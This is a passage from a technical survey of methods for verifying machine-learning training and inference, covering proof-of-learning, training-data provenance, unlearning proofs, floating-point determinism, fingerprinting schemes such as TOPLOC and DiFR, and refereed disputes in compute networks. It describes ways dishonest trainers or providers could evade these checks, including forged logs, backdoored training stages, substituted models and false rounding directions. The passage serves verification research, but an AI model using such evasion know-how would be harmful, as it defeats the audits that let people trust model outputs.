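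In tests on CIFAR and MNIST with 1,000 stages, checking 50 of them took each verifier 6.1% of the training time, or about 31% in total for the five verifiers assigned to each task. The forgeries of Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues never passed, which is unsurprising because the prover can't choose the data or the learning rate and has no tolerance to exploit. Zhao and colleagues add that Weihang Cao and others have since extended the approach in a system called SEDULity (2025), which uses scheduling to reduce the energy that competing provers waste.

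The guarantee covers only people who cheat to save computation. Someone who wants to plant a backdoor may corrupt a single stage and accept the risk of losing the reward. Checking 50 of 1,000 stages would include that stage 5% of the time, and if the attacker disguises it as one trained with an alternative seed, the chance of being caught falls to 2.5%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that cheaters may have outside motives and propose adding anomaly detection. The scheme also fits outsourced training much better than a developer's account of its own training, because a developer chooses its own data and settings.

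The exact match is the most fragile part. In a footnote, Zhao and colleagues concede that different machines may round differently, and propose going back to a tolerance, using high-precision arithmetic to keep it too low for any "meaningful" attack. A forger who can't control the learning rate would have much less room to exploit it. Their tests used one computer with one model of GPU, so the results don't show how low the tolerance could be between different machines.

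## Proving what data a model was or was not trained on, 2022 to 2026

Copyright holders, patients and regulators mostly care about particular data: a novel, a medical record, a collection of hacking tutorials. A developer might have to prove any of three claims about it:

- The model trained on this data.
- The model did not train on this data.
- The developer has removed this data from a model that did train on it.

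Proving that a model was trained on particular data is easiest, because the developer only has to point to one place in the training log. Proving that the data was not used requires covering the entire log, because one undeclared batch containing it would make the claim false. Proving that data was removed requires proof of non-use for every later version of the model and a definition of what it means to remove data from trained weights.

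### Tying the log to the dataset

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses "proof-of-training-data" to mean any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In the paper's version, the prover gives the verifier the dataset, code, settings and checkpoints, and trusts it to keep them secret. Proof-of-learning only tries to make forgery cost more than training. The paper sets a higher standard, because a developer hiding illegal data might be willing to spend more on a false log than on the model.

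Their main defence takes away the prover's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. She hashes every example and computes a seed

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where r is a 32-bit number that she may pick, so that she can run the same experiment several times. The seed determines the initial weights, the order of the examples and which examples she holds out for validation. If she changes one character of one example, she gets an unrelated starting point and an unrelated order. A forger can then no longer arrange the initial weights to resemble a target model. She also can't tailor a batch to the weights it will meet, because she has to fix all the data before she knows those weights.

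Choi and colleagues give only an informal argument that honest training on a different dataset would not produce the same final weights. The argument fails for linear models, which reach the same final weights from any starting weights. For large networks, it relies on the observation that training runs with different starting weights produce final weights that are far apart.

### What a checkpoint remembers

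The verifier still has to check that the checkpoints came from the declared data in the declared order, preferably without replaying much of the run. Choi and colleagues found a cheap sign of this. A language model fits the examples it has just seen slightly better than other text, and this advantage fades as training continues. For an example d and weights W, they define

M(d, W) = average loss on the validation examples − loss on d.

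Suppose that between two checkpoints the validation loss falls from 3.20 to 3.15, while the loss on d falls from 3.25 to 3.05. Then M rises from −0.05 to 0.10, a jump of 0.15. The verifier samples examples that the model supposedly trained on between those checkpoints and counts how many have a larger jump than the median for the whole training set. If the declared order were false, each would exceed the median with probability 1/2, and the chance of at least 70 out of 100 doing so would be about 1 in 25,000.

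The tests used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, with 18 checkpoints saved over 8.8 billion tokens, and three published Pythia models with up to a billion weights. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Sampling 1% of the data uses about 1.3% of the training compute, and each of the 18 segments the verifier replays adds another 5.6%.

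The same measurements can show whether the prover skipped data she declared. By definition, 10% of validation examples fall in the bottom tenth of validation jumps. Skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about 10% of them should fall there too, while examples the model trained on rarely do. If 4% of a segment's examples fall there, the prover skipped at most about 40% of the segment.

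| Attack | What the prover does | What Choi and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the data in between | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints don't remember the data before it |
| Interpolation | Fills that gap with checkpoints on a straight line | The invented checkpoints fail the memory test, even with 1% of the data |
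| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The estimated upper limit on skipped data rises, so the verifier replays the segment |
| Addition | Trains on undeclared data as well | The memory test finds nothing, but the weights move further than usual and replay gives a different result |

Undeclared data is hard to detect because the verifier can't test whether a model has memorized text he has never seen. The smallest addition in these experiments was 5% of a segment, which is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 200 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions, so it can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. It could also miss small direct edits to the weights, combinations of attacks, and a learning rate temporarily lower than the prover reported. The fixed data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the data doesn't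 exist until the model generates it.

### Recording every update

Catching undeclared data requires checking the updates themselves. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) do this during training. Their software records a hash of each batch, a hash of the optimizer's state, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after each update. The fingerprint is the product of each weight matrix with a fixed, much thinner matrix. Liu and Sharma prove that any change to the weights that preserves the fingerprint must alter many weights at once. The software also replays a random 1% of the updates on the trainer's own hardware and signs the results, so a reader has to check only the signed record.

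On a model with two billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected undeclared data far more reliably than the method of Choi and colleagues, although the tests spread that data evenly over the run. Because only 1% of updates are replayed, a trainer who makes 300 false updates has about a 5% chance that none of them is replayed. If she puts all the undeclared data into a single update, the chance that it isn't replayed is 99%.

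The guarantee also depends on what signs the record. In a purely cryptographic version, a general-purpose proof system would prove that the recording software ran correctly. Liu and Sharma instead timed a version that relies on an obfuscated program on the trainer's machine, and they assume the trainer can't alter the program or extract its keys. A conference might accept that assumption for a leaderboard, but a government probably shouldn't accept it when checking a rival's model.

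### Signed datasets

Some zero-knowledge systems try to prove provenance without proving the training. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, consider a hospital that signs a description of an approved dataset, including a Merkle-style root of its contents. A company fine-tunes a language model on the data and wants to show users that its answers come from a model trained on it. It proves that:

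- it holds a valid signature on the description
- a committed difference ΔW equals the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights
- it correctly multiplied ΔW by vectors derived from the secret random values in its commitments to the description and signature
- a hash ties the description to the user's question and the answer.

None of these statements involves a training step. A company could get the hospital's signature, fine-tune the model on scraped forum posts instead, and still prove all four truthfully, since the equations hold for any ΔW. The formal soundness definition doesn't exclude this, because a proof counts as forged under it only if the hospital never signed the description. So the paper's claim that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data doesn't follow.

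The reported speed is also unclear. Namazi and colleagues give 1.45 seconds for a proof covering 32 layers but 122 seconds in their comparison with other systems. They also list identical timings for 8, 16 and 32 layers and for one, two and three datasets, which suggests a mistake in at least one of the tables.

To close the gap, the company also has to prove the training computation, which takes much more computing power. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the provider commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can then ask for further proofs about the committed data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also combines proofs of training with data provenance.

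### Proving that an item is absent

Once a developer has committed to a dataset with a Merkle tree, it is easy to prove that an item is in the dataset. The tree can also prove that an item is absent if the developer sorts the items by their hashes before building it. Suppose the hashes are 12, 27, 58 and 91, and a songwriter asks about a lyric whose hash is 40. The developer opens the second and third leaves, 27 and 58. The songwriter checks both against the published root and sees that they are neighbours. In a sorted list, 40 would have to be between them, so the lyric isn't in the dataset.

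The developer also has to prove, once, that the list is sorted. Otherwise she could hide 40 at the end, after 91, and still open 27 and 58 as neighbours. For a billion items, each opening takes 30 hashes, so the proof of absence is about two kilobytes. The proof reveals the hashes of two other items, which somebody could use to test guesses about the dataset. The developer can avoid this by proving the same facts in zero knowledge.

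This proves only that one exact string is missing. An extra space gives the lyric a completely different hash. Standardizing spaces and capital letters before hashing helps with trivial changes, and hashing overlapping passages finds a verse inside a longer document. Liu and Sharma let a verifier search for any fragment by using a rolling hash, which is quick to update as a window slides along the text. But a paraphrase, a translation or another model's summary of a novel needn't share any passage with the original. To prove that nothing in the dataset resembles the novel, the developer would need a definition of resemblance and would have to compare the novel with every item.

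The proof also covers only the committed dataset. Without evidence that the weights came from that dataset alone, the developer can leave the lyric out of the tree and train on it anyway.

### Proofs of unlearning

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand that companies delete their data, and researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to remove an example's influence from a trained model. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022) set out to let users check that a company had unlearned their data. A single proof isn't enough, because the company could add the data back later.

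Their protocol therefore runs in rounds. In each round, the company either adds data or deletes it, and publishes new commitments to the model and the dataset. It also keeps a list of every record it has ever deleted. It then proves that:

1. it updated the model with the agreed training or unlearning algorithm
2. the current dataset contains nothing from the list of deleted records
3. the list still contains everything that was on it before.

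Anyone who requested a deletion also gets an individual proof that the record is absent, built from hash chains instead of a sorted tree. Formally, the protocol is secure if any efficient cheating company has at most a negligible probability of producing valid proofs for every round when a record it proved deleted is later back in the dataset.

Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented it for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, with three unlearning methods. The first, retraining from scratch without the record, removes the record's influence completely but takes a lot of computation. The other two are approximate. One takes extra training steps that increase the loss on the record, and the other, "amnesiac" unlearning, subtracts the updates that the record caused.

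Amnesiac unlearning can leave some of a deleted example's influence in the model. In the single-weight model from the first section, the example x = 2 with answer 6 moved the weight from 1 to 1.8. Suppose a second example, x = 1 with answer 3, then moves it to 1.92. To delete the first example, the company subtracts that example's update of 0.8 and gets 1.12. Retraining on the second example alone would have given 1.2. The results differ because the second update started from a weight that the first example had already changed. A valid proof of unlearning would show that the company did the subtraction correctly, even though some of the first example's influence remains.

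This protocol doesn't rule out copies either. Each record includes a user's identifier, and Eisenhofer and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where a company adds the same data back under another identifier. A public log of all additions could reveal identical copies, but a match wouldn't prove that the company cheated, because an honest user might have submitted the same data. The proofs also don't show that the company uses the updated model to answer customers.

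### The same weights from different data

Inspecting the model for traces of a record can't settle whether the developer trained on it, as Thudi and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021). In the single-weight model, the gradient on x = 2 with answer 6 is −16. The gradient on x = 1 with answer 9 is the same, 2 × 1 × (1 − 9) = −16. Both examples move the weight from 1 to 1.8, so neither the final weight nor a log of all the weights can show which one the developer used. Thudi and colleagues conclude that researchers need to redefine unlearning, for instance by restricting the training process so that such substitutes are harder to find. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite this result as a reason for proving that the algorithm ran.

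Real networks have millions of weights, and the substitute batch has to give nearly the same gradient for all of them. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes two ways to search for such a batch. A forger can draw many random batches from the remaining data and keep the closest match, or replace each deleted example with the most similar one in the same category. Both give only approximate matches, so a replay exposes the forgery if the mismatch is larger than ordinary hardware noise.

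Exact forging appears to be much harder, at least within a fixed dataset. In 2023, Teodora Baluta and colleagues gave conditions under which no other batch from the dataset could have produced exactly the same update, and every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions. A forger who invents new examples has more choice. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, she has to solve a system of linear equations, and each solution gives her a forged batch. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) assumes a smooth loss function and bounds the volume of possible replacements whose gradients come within a given distance of the original.

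Thudi and colleagues' argument therefore shows that deletion can't be judged from the weights, but it is much weaker against a log with committed data. Choi and colleagues point out that their fixed data order rules out forged logs of this kind, because the prover can't choose a convenient batch after seeing the gradient she needs to match. *zkUnlearner* also claims to resist both search methods it describes.

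### Membership inference as evidence

All of these methods need the developer's cooperation. An author who suspects that a company trained a model on her novel usually has access only to the finished model. She might try *membership inference*, which predicts from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The simplest version, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) uses as an illustration, is to measure the model's loss on the example and guess that it was in the training data if the loss is low.

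The loss could also be low because the novel is formulaic, or because reviews and fan sites quote it at length. To convince a court, the author has to show that her test would rarely flag a model that had not trained on the book. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that she can't estimate this false positive rate. She would need models trained on the same data without her novel, but she doesn't know what the other data was, and retraining a large model is far too expensive. Testing the method on other books doesn't solve the problem, because those books may be easier or harder to predict than hers.

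*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers how a model's owner could rebut a claim that the model was trained on particular data. A company accused of training on a novel could produce a training log that omits it, but the log is weak evidence if the company could have forged it.

Zhang, Das and their co-authors recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid the statistical problem: planted "canaries", watermarked data, and extraction of the text from the model. To plant a canary, an author generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random with her novel, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the company never trained on her page, the published string has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. The memory test of Choi and colleagues is more reliable than ordinary membership inference for a similar reason, since the verifier can use the hash-derived order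 to determine what a false log would look like. Canaries work only for authors who planted them before the company collected its data. For a book already in circulation, getting the model to reproduce long passages word for word is much stronger evidence than a low loss.

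## Floating-point nondeterminism and the work to control it, 2023 to 2026

The replay errors that proof-of-learning has to tolerate come from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and near 100,000,000 the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. When a computer calculates (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000, it rounds away the 1 and gets 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Sums with more terms can have more possible results. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

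### Why the order changes

A GPU can compute a sum of 1,000 terms on one core, or give 250 terms to each of four cores and add the four subtotals. The usual inference software combines the subtotals in a fixed order, regardless of which core finishes first. For this reason, Thinking Machines Lab found that the unpredictable order in which cores finish, which engineers often blame for nondeterminism, is mostly not the cause in inference. Repeating one matrix product 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical bits every time.

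The main cause is variation in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together, and when there are few requests, it splits each sum among more cores to keep the hardware busy. The order of additions used to compute one customer's reply therefore depends on how many other people are using the service.

Different types of GPU add further variation because they have different numbers of cores and amounts of fast memory, so software divides the work differently on each, as Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They also found that five types of GPU with the same random seed produced the same random numbers only when generating at most 40,960 at a time.

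These differences usually affect only the last digits of a token's score, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Every later token can then change too, because each depends on the text before it. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, with random sampling switched off. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

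### Batch-invariant kernels

A *kernel* is the program that a GPU runs for one operation. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, for the three operations that involve long sums: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration for every size, which made it about 20% slower than Nvidia's tuned library. Attention also sums over all the earlier tokens, and a standard kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 under one load and a different number of pieces under another. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

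With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. An 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short replies with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. The company had put little effort into optimization.

Serving engines, the programs that run models for customers, soon adopted the idea. The Thinking Machines demonstration ran on vLLM, and in the same month LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels need new code for each operation and slow down even the requests that don't need determinism. They instead generate tokens speculatively and then verify them.

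With batch-invariant kernels, an auditor who has the weights, the prompt and the same setup can regenerate a reply and require an exact match. But these kernels can still give different results on another type of GPU or another software version, which is a problem for a provider that runs a mix of them.

### Reproducing a training run on another GPU

Srivastava and colleagues wanted training runs on different GPUs to match exactly. In their setting, a client pays a company to train a model, and an auditor repeats the run on other hardware. If both runs produce identical weights at every checkpoint, the auditor only needs to compare hashes, and there is no tolerance on the weights for a forger to exploit.

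The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round every layer's results to 32 bits, in the forward pass and in the gradient computation. A different order of additions changes only the last few of the 64 bits, so rounding usually removes the difference. Rounding fails to do so when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, if both rounded to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.4999 would become 2 and the auditor's 2.5001 would become 3, and their runs would diverge from there.

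The trainer therefore logs the direction, "down", and the auditor rounds down too. But copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both would normally round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. So the trainer logs "ignore" when her result is close to the rounded value. For convolutions, she logs a direction only if the result is more than 0.305 of a step from the rounded value. For normalization layers the threshold is 0.499, just below the rounding boundary at 0.5. These thresholds come from running the layers on sampled inputs, so a discrepancy larger than any in the sample could still cause a mismatch.

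The team trained a ResNet-50 (23 million weights) for 100 epochs and fine-tuned a GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. Every pairing of three Nvidia GPUs (A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti) gave identical weights.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed log per training step | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time per step | 28 s | 11 s |
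| Auditor's time per step | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Corrections the auditor made per step | about 25 | about 21 |

It is unclear from the label whether the baseline already used 64-bit arithmetic. If it did, the overhead over ordinary training is higher than shown, because consumer GPUs such as the RTX 2080 Ti are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit.

The ResNet-50 log takes up 96 MB per step, about as much as the model's weights, so the log for the full run of about 78,000 steps would fill 7.5 terabytes. Srivastava and colleagues say that their log for GPT-2 is over 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB of weights that proof-of-learning would save at every step. But 117 million 32-bit weights take up only 0.47 GB, so the log is probably only about 25 times smaller.

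The auditor needed only about 25 of ResNet-50's 456 million log entries per step, but nobody can yet predict which ones it will need. When the team rounded away six more bits, the auditor needed no corrections and accuracy didn't change, but training took longer.

A dishonest trainer could also log false rounding directions to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little influence, because the auditor follows the log only where the auditor's own value is near a rounding boundary. With n such values, the trainer could choose among 2ⁿ models, all trained on the right data with the right settings. They also found that hardware noise moved the final weights by a distance of 1.1, while changing the order of the data moved them by 133. But the correction rule they published doesn't include this safeguard. An auditor who gets 2.9 and reads "down" will round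 to 2, so the trainer could choose either neighbour for every value in the log. Each change is tiny, but there are hundreds of millions per step. The auditor can prevent this by rejecting any direction that is implausible given the auditor's own value.

The method also requires an auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights to repeat the full training run. The team left training across many GPUs to future work. Verde, a later system for settling disputes between providers, doesn't need the log because it fixes the order of operations on every type of GPU.

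### TOPLOC

Other researchers accept floating-point noise and test whether its size is within the expected range. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves, once every 32 tokens, the positions and values of the 128 largest entries in the model's last hidden layer, the vector from which it computes the token scores. Large entries come out nearly the same on different hardware, but rounding can completely change small ones, which are often the difference between two almost equal numbers.

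The provider encodes the 128 pairs as a polynomial, in modular arithmetic, whose value at each position is the recorded entry. It then sends the polynomial's coefficients, which take 258 bytes with the modulus, compared with 768 bytes for saving the pairs directly.

The verifier needs the weights and the prompt. He feeds the prompt and the finished reply through the model in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained partly on strangers' computers, says this check can run up to 100 times faster than generating the reply token by token. He then finds the 128 largest entries himself and compares them with the polynomial's values. He rejects the reply if more than 38 have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

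Across two GPU types and three attention implementations, honest replies had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a substituted model at least 125. Ong and colleagues therefore report 100% accuracy, but they chose the thresholds after seeing these measurements, so the result is weak evidence of the error rate on unfamiliar hardware.

The paper acknowledges that the method may miss 8-bit arithmetic, small changes to a prompt, and slight fine-tuning. It doesn't test compression of the model's stored attention data (the KV cache). A more serious gap is that the fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A provider can generate the reply with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit a genuine fingerprint.

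### DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, close that gap by checking the choice of each token. Their main method, Token-DiFR, requires no record except the reply. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the server adds random noise to every token's score and picks the highest total:

total = score + T × noise,

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A verifier who knows the random seed can reproduce the noise exactly. He recomputes the totals and measures how far the provider's token falls below the winner.

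Suppose T = 1, "Queens" has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.1, and "New" has a score of 4.2 and noise of 0.8. The totals are 5.1 and 5.0, so the server should pick "Queens". If the reply has "New" instead, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. A token with a total of 2.0 would leave a gap of 3.1, which rounding almost certainly couldn't explain. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

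Honest runs agreed with the verifier on over 98% of tokens, but a slightly altered model often agrees on over 95%, so a single token is weak evidence. In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. When Karvonen and colleagues counted several GPU setups as honest, the standard score for the 30-billion-weight model failed to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or a bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. A score that gives more weight to rare large gaps detected both. For the same model, one unmodified software library differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit KV cache did. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably left that library out of the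 honest group, but this means someone must decide which software counts as honest before the test can be used.

Their second method, Activation-DiFR, resembles TOPLOC. The provider multiplies the hidden layer by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few numbers, and the verifier compares these with the numbers it computes itself. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect an 8-bit KV cache across two types of GPU, while TOPLOC needed 32 for the same reliability.

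Fingerprinting can't check sampling either. A provider could still save money by generating text with a cheap enough small model, then running the correct model over the finished text to produce the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues report that processing a finished text often has three to five times the throughput of generating one, so they overstate the protection when they argue that a cheating provider gains nothing because it has to run the correct model anyway. They recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

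### Exact replay or a statistical test

| Method | What it adds to the provider's or trainer's work | What the verifier needs | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | About 60% more time in the early test | Weights, prompt, any sampling seed, same GPU type and software | Nothing that changes the output |
| Logged rounding | 17% to 38% more time, and the log | Data, settings, the log, and compute for a full run | False rounding directions |
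| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Weights and prompt | Text from another model, small edits |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing | Weights, prompt, seed and sampling code | Changes that affect few tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | From under 1 to about 30 bytes per token | Weights, prompt and the seed for the random matrix | Text from another model |

Token-DiFR is probably the best choice for a customer who suspects that a provider has quantized an open model. It takes one pass per reply and needs only a few thousand tokens. It already works without a shared seed on providers that let customers turn off random sampling, although a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests.

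A statistical test is much weaker against someone who wants to change one particular word. Rounding alone could cause up to ten mismatches in a 500-token reply, so a provider could switch a token wherever two were nearly tied and blame the hardware. That is less freedom than forgers had under proof-of-learning, but it might be enough to turn a "yes" into a "no", a switch that exact replay would expose.

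All of these methods require the weights, so an auditor with access could use them, but customers of a closed model can't. Customers could check a cryptographic proof instead, but that requires a precise rule for what counts as a correct result. Solberg provides this rule by replacing the model with an integer version, and Song does so by setting an error bound for each floating-point operation.

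## Refereed disputes and decentralized compute networks, 2011 to 2026

Even when a computation can be reproduced exactly, an auditor has to repeat all of it to check the result. A client can avoid this by hiring two parties to do the same work. The client accepts the result if their answers match, and if they differ, a referee with very little computing power can work out who is wrong. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, gave a protocol of this kind for any efficiently computable function and built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name.

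### Finding the disputed step

A computation can be described as a sequence of states, each holding the whole contents of memory after one step. Both parties commit to their states with Merkle roots. If the program has 1,000,000 steps, and Alice and Bob agree on the starting state but not on the final one, the referee asks both for the root after step 500,000. If the roots match, the referee looks next at the second half, and otherwise at the first. Every round halves the range, and since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 rounds leave a single step, where Alice and Bob agree on the state before it but not on the state after it. They send the referee the few memory cells that the step reads, with Merkle paths to the agreed root, and the referee carries out the step, which may be one addition.

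An honest party always wins. If Alice is honest, every state she and Bob agree on is correct, so the referee starts from a correct state and gets her result. Bob can't supply false memory contents without finding a hash collision.

The guarantee requires at least one honest party. If Alice and Bob give the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Among strangers on the internet, Alice and Bob may be the same person. If a network assigns each job to two machines at random, somebody who controls a tenth of the machines would get both copies about 1% of the time. If it assigns each job to five machines, that person would get all five copies about once in 100,000 jobs.

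### opML

Blockchains gave the weak referee a practical use. A smart contract is a program that every computer maintaining a blockchain runs for itself, which makes computation extremely expensive. Ethereum, the best-known blockchain with such contracts, charges for it in units of *gas*. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of over 3 billion gas for multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 integer matrices, at a time when a block could hold about 30 million. A contract can't run a language model, but it can easily run a single disputed instruction. Arbitrum and other "optimistic rollups" already settled disputes over batches of transactions this way, and Microsoft's Agatha (2021) had extended the idea to neural networks.

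In opML, a provider runs the model on its own machine and posts the result with a deposit. During a *challenge period*, anyone else who posts a deposit can recompute the result and dispute it. The two sides then repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until only one instruction of a simulated processor remains. A smart contract runs that instruction to decide the dispute, and the loser forfeits its deposit. If nobody disputes the result during the challenge period, it becomes final.

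Conway and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that takes up about 26 gigabytes, but the simulated processor is slow and can hold only 4. They therefore split the dispute into two phases. The parties first bisect over whole operations, such as one matrix product, which they run at normal speed on their own hardware. The parties then translate only the disputed operation into instructions for the simulated processor, load its data piece by piece, and bisect again. Fixed-point arithmetic and software emulation of floating-point hardware keep results identical on different machines.

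In *opML is All You Need*, Conway and Yao report that a complete challenge took under 20 minutes for this LLaMA model on a PC without a GPU, and under a minute for a small digit classifier. They ran these tests on a local copy of Ethereum, where nobody competes for space in the next block. They expect a challenge period of less than ten minutes. *Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a rival network, calls seven days typical, but that is the usual period for financial rollups. A few minutes is probably enough for a generated picture, but it is risky for a contract that moves a lot of money, because an attacker would only have to keep honest challengers out of a few blocks.

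A commenter on Conway and Yao's post described an easier attack. The provider posts a false result but keeps the input secret, so nobody can recompute the result before the challenge period ends. The developers replied that they assume every verifier can get the input and the model, which requires a separate storage service. This assumption makes opML unsuitable for private prompts and closed models.

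### Verde and RepOps

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted refereed delegation to training. Most of the researchers work at Gensyn, which is developing a network for machine learning on other people's computers.

The protocol first finds the training step at which two trainers diverged. Because hashes are short, each trainer can send hashes of up to 100 checkpoints at once instead of one per round. The referee finds the first mismatch, and the trainers rerun only the interval just before it, with more frequent checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, searching a run of a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20. The trainers repeat about 1% of the training, but for a model with 8 billion weights they must store a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints per round, they store a few hundred gigabytes and repeat just over 5%.

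The protocol then finds the first operation in that step on which the trainers differ. Each trainer lists every operation in the forward pass, the gradient computation and the weight update, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checkpoint's hash is the Merkle root of this list, so a trainer can't change her list between the two phases. At the first difference, the referee checks the operation against the model the client specified, and the inputs against the earlier outputs that both trainers accept. The referee has to run the operation only if the trainers agree on the operation and its inputs but report different outputs. Even the largest operation in a transformer can be split into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes each.

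All of this requires honest trainers to get bit-for-bit identical results. Gensyn's RepOps library ensures this by fixing the order of additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum, and RepOps computes the entries in parallel but adds each entry's terms in sequence. This may leave part of the GPU idle, especially when the matrices are small. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch with Nvidia's tuned routines.

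| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two trainers have to do the work, so training the 1-billion-weight model takes about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run on A100s and about 9.5 times on T4s. Both figures are far below the factor of at least 10,000 that Arun and colleagues gave for cryptographic proofs in early 2025, though later systems have narrowed the gap. The baseline is ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but developers usually train in 16 bits, which is faster, so the overhead compared with normal practice is higher than the table shows. RepOps also worked only with one GPU per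 trainer, and the team left multi-GPU training to future work. Until somebody solves that, Verde can't settle disputes about large models, which train on thousands of chips.

### Disputes that allow for rounding

In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) keep the dispute process but don't require the two sides' results to match bit for bit. They measured how much each operation's results normally differ across four types of GPU, and the model's owner publishes these thresholds in advance. A challenger looks for the first part of the model where the provider's values differ from the challenger's by more than the threshold. The two sides repeat this on smaller and smaller parts until they reach one operation whose inputs they have both accepted. Splitting the model in two each time takes about 11 rounds, and splitting it into 12 or more parts takes about three. The provider can use its normal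 software, and an 8-billion-parameter model ran 0.3% slower.

Tolerances like these made forgery possible in proof-of-learning, so Yao and colleagues tried to change a model's answer with small errors that stay within the permitted range. The attack never worked against the measured thresholds, but it sometimes worked against looser bounds that they calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, in up to 2.4% of attempts on the 8-billion-parameter model. A contract can enforce the calculated bounds with a single check. Applying the measured thresholds requires a committee to rerun the operation and vote, so this stricter test needs an honest majority instead of one honest party.

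### Deposits and random checks

Decentralized compute networks need a check of this kind because anyone can join under any name and collect payment for text generated by a cheaper model than the client requested. The client usually has no contract to enforce and may not know who the provider is. Running every job twice would double the cost, so many networks plan to take a deposit from each provider, recheck a random share of jobs, and confiscate some or all of the deposit if a check fails. Song calls one family of these schemes proof-of-sampling and notes that its verifiers must hold the model and put down their own deposits.

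The size of the penalty follows from a short calculation. Let R be the payment for a job, C the cost of doing it honestly, C′ the cost of faking it, q the probability of being caught and P the penalty. The expected profits are

- honest: R − C
- cheating: R − C′ − qP.

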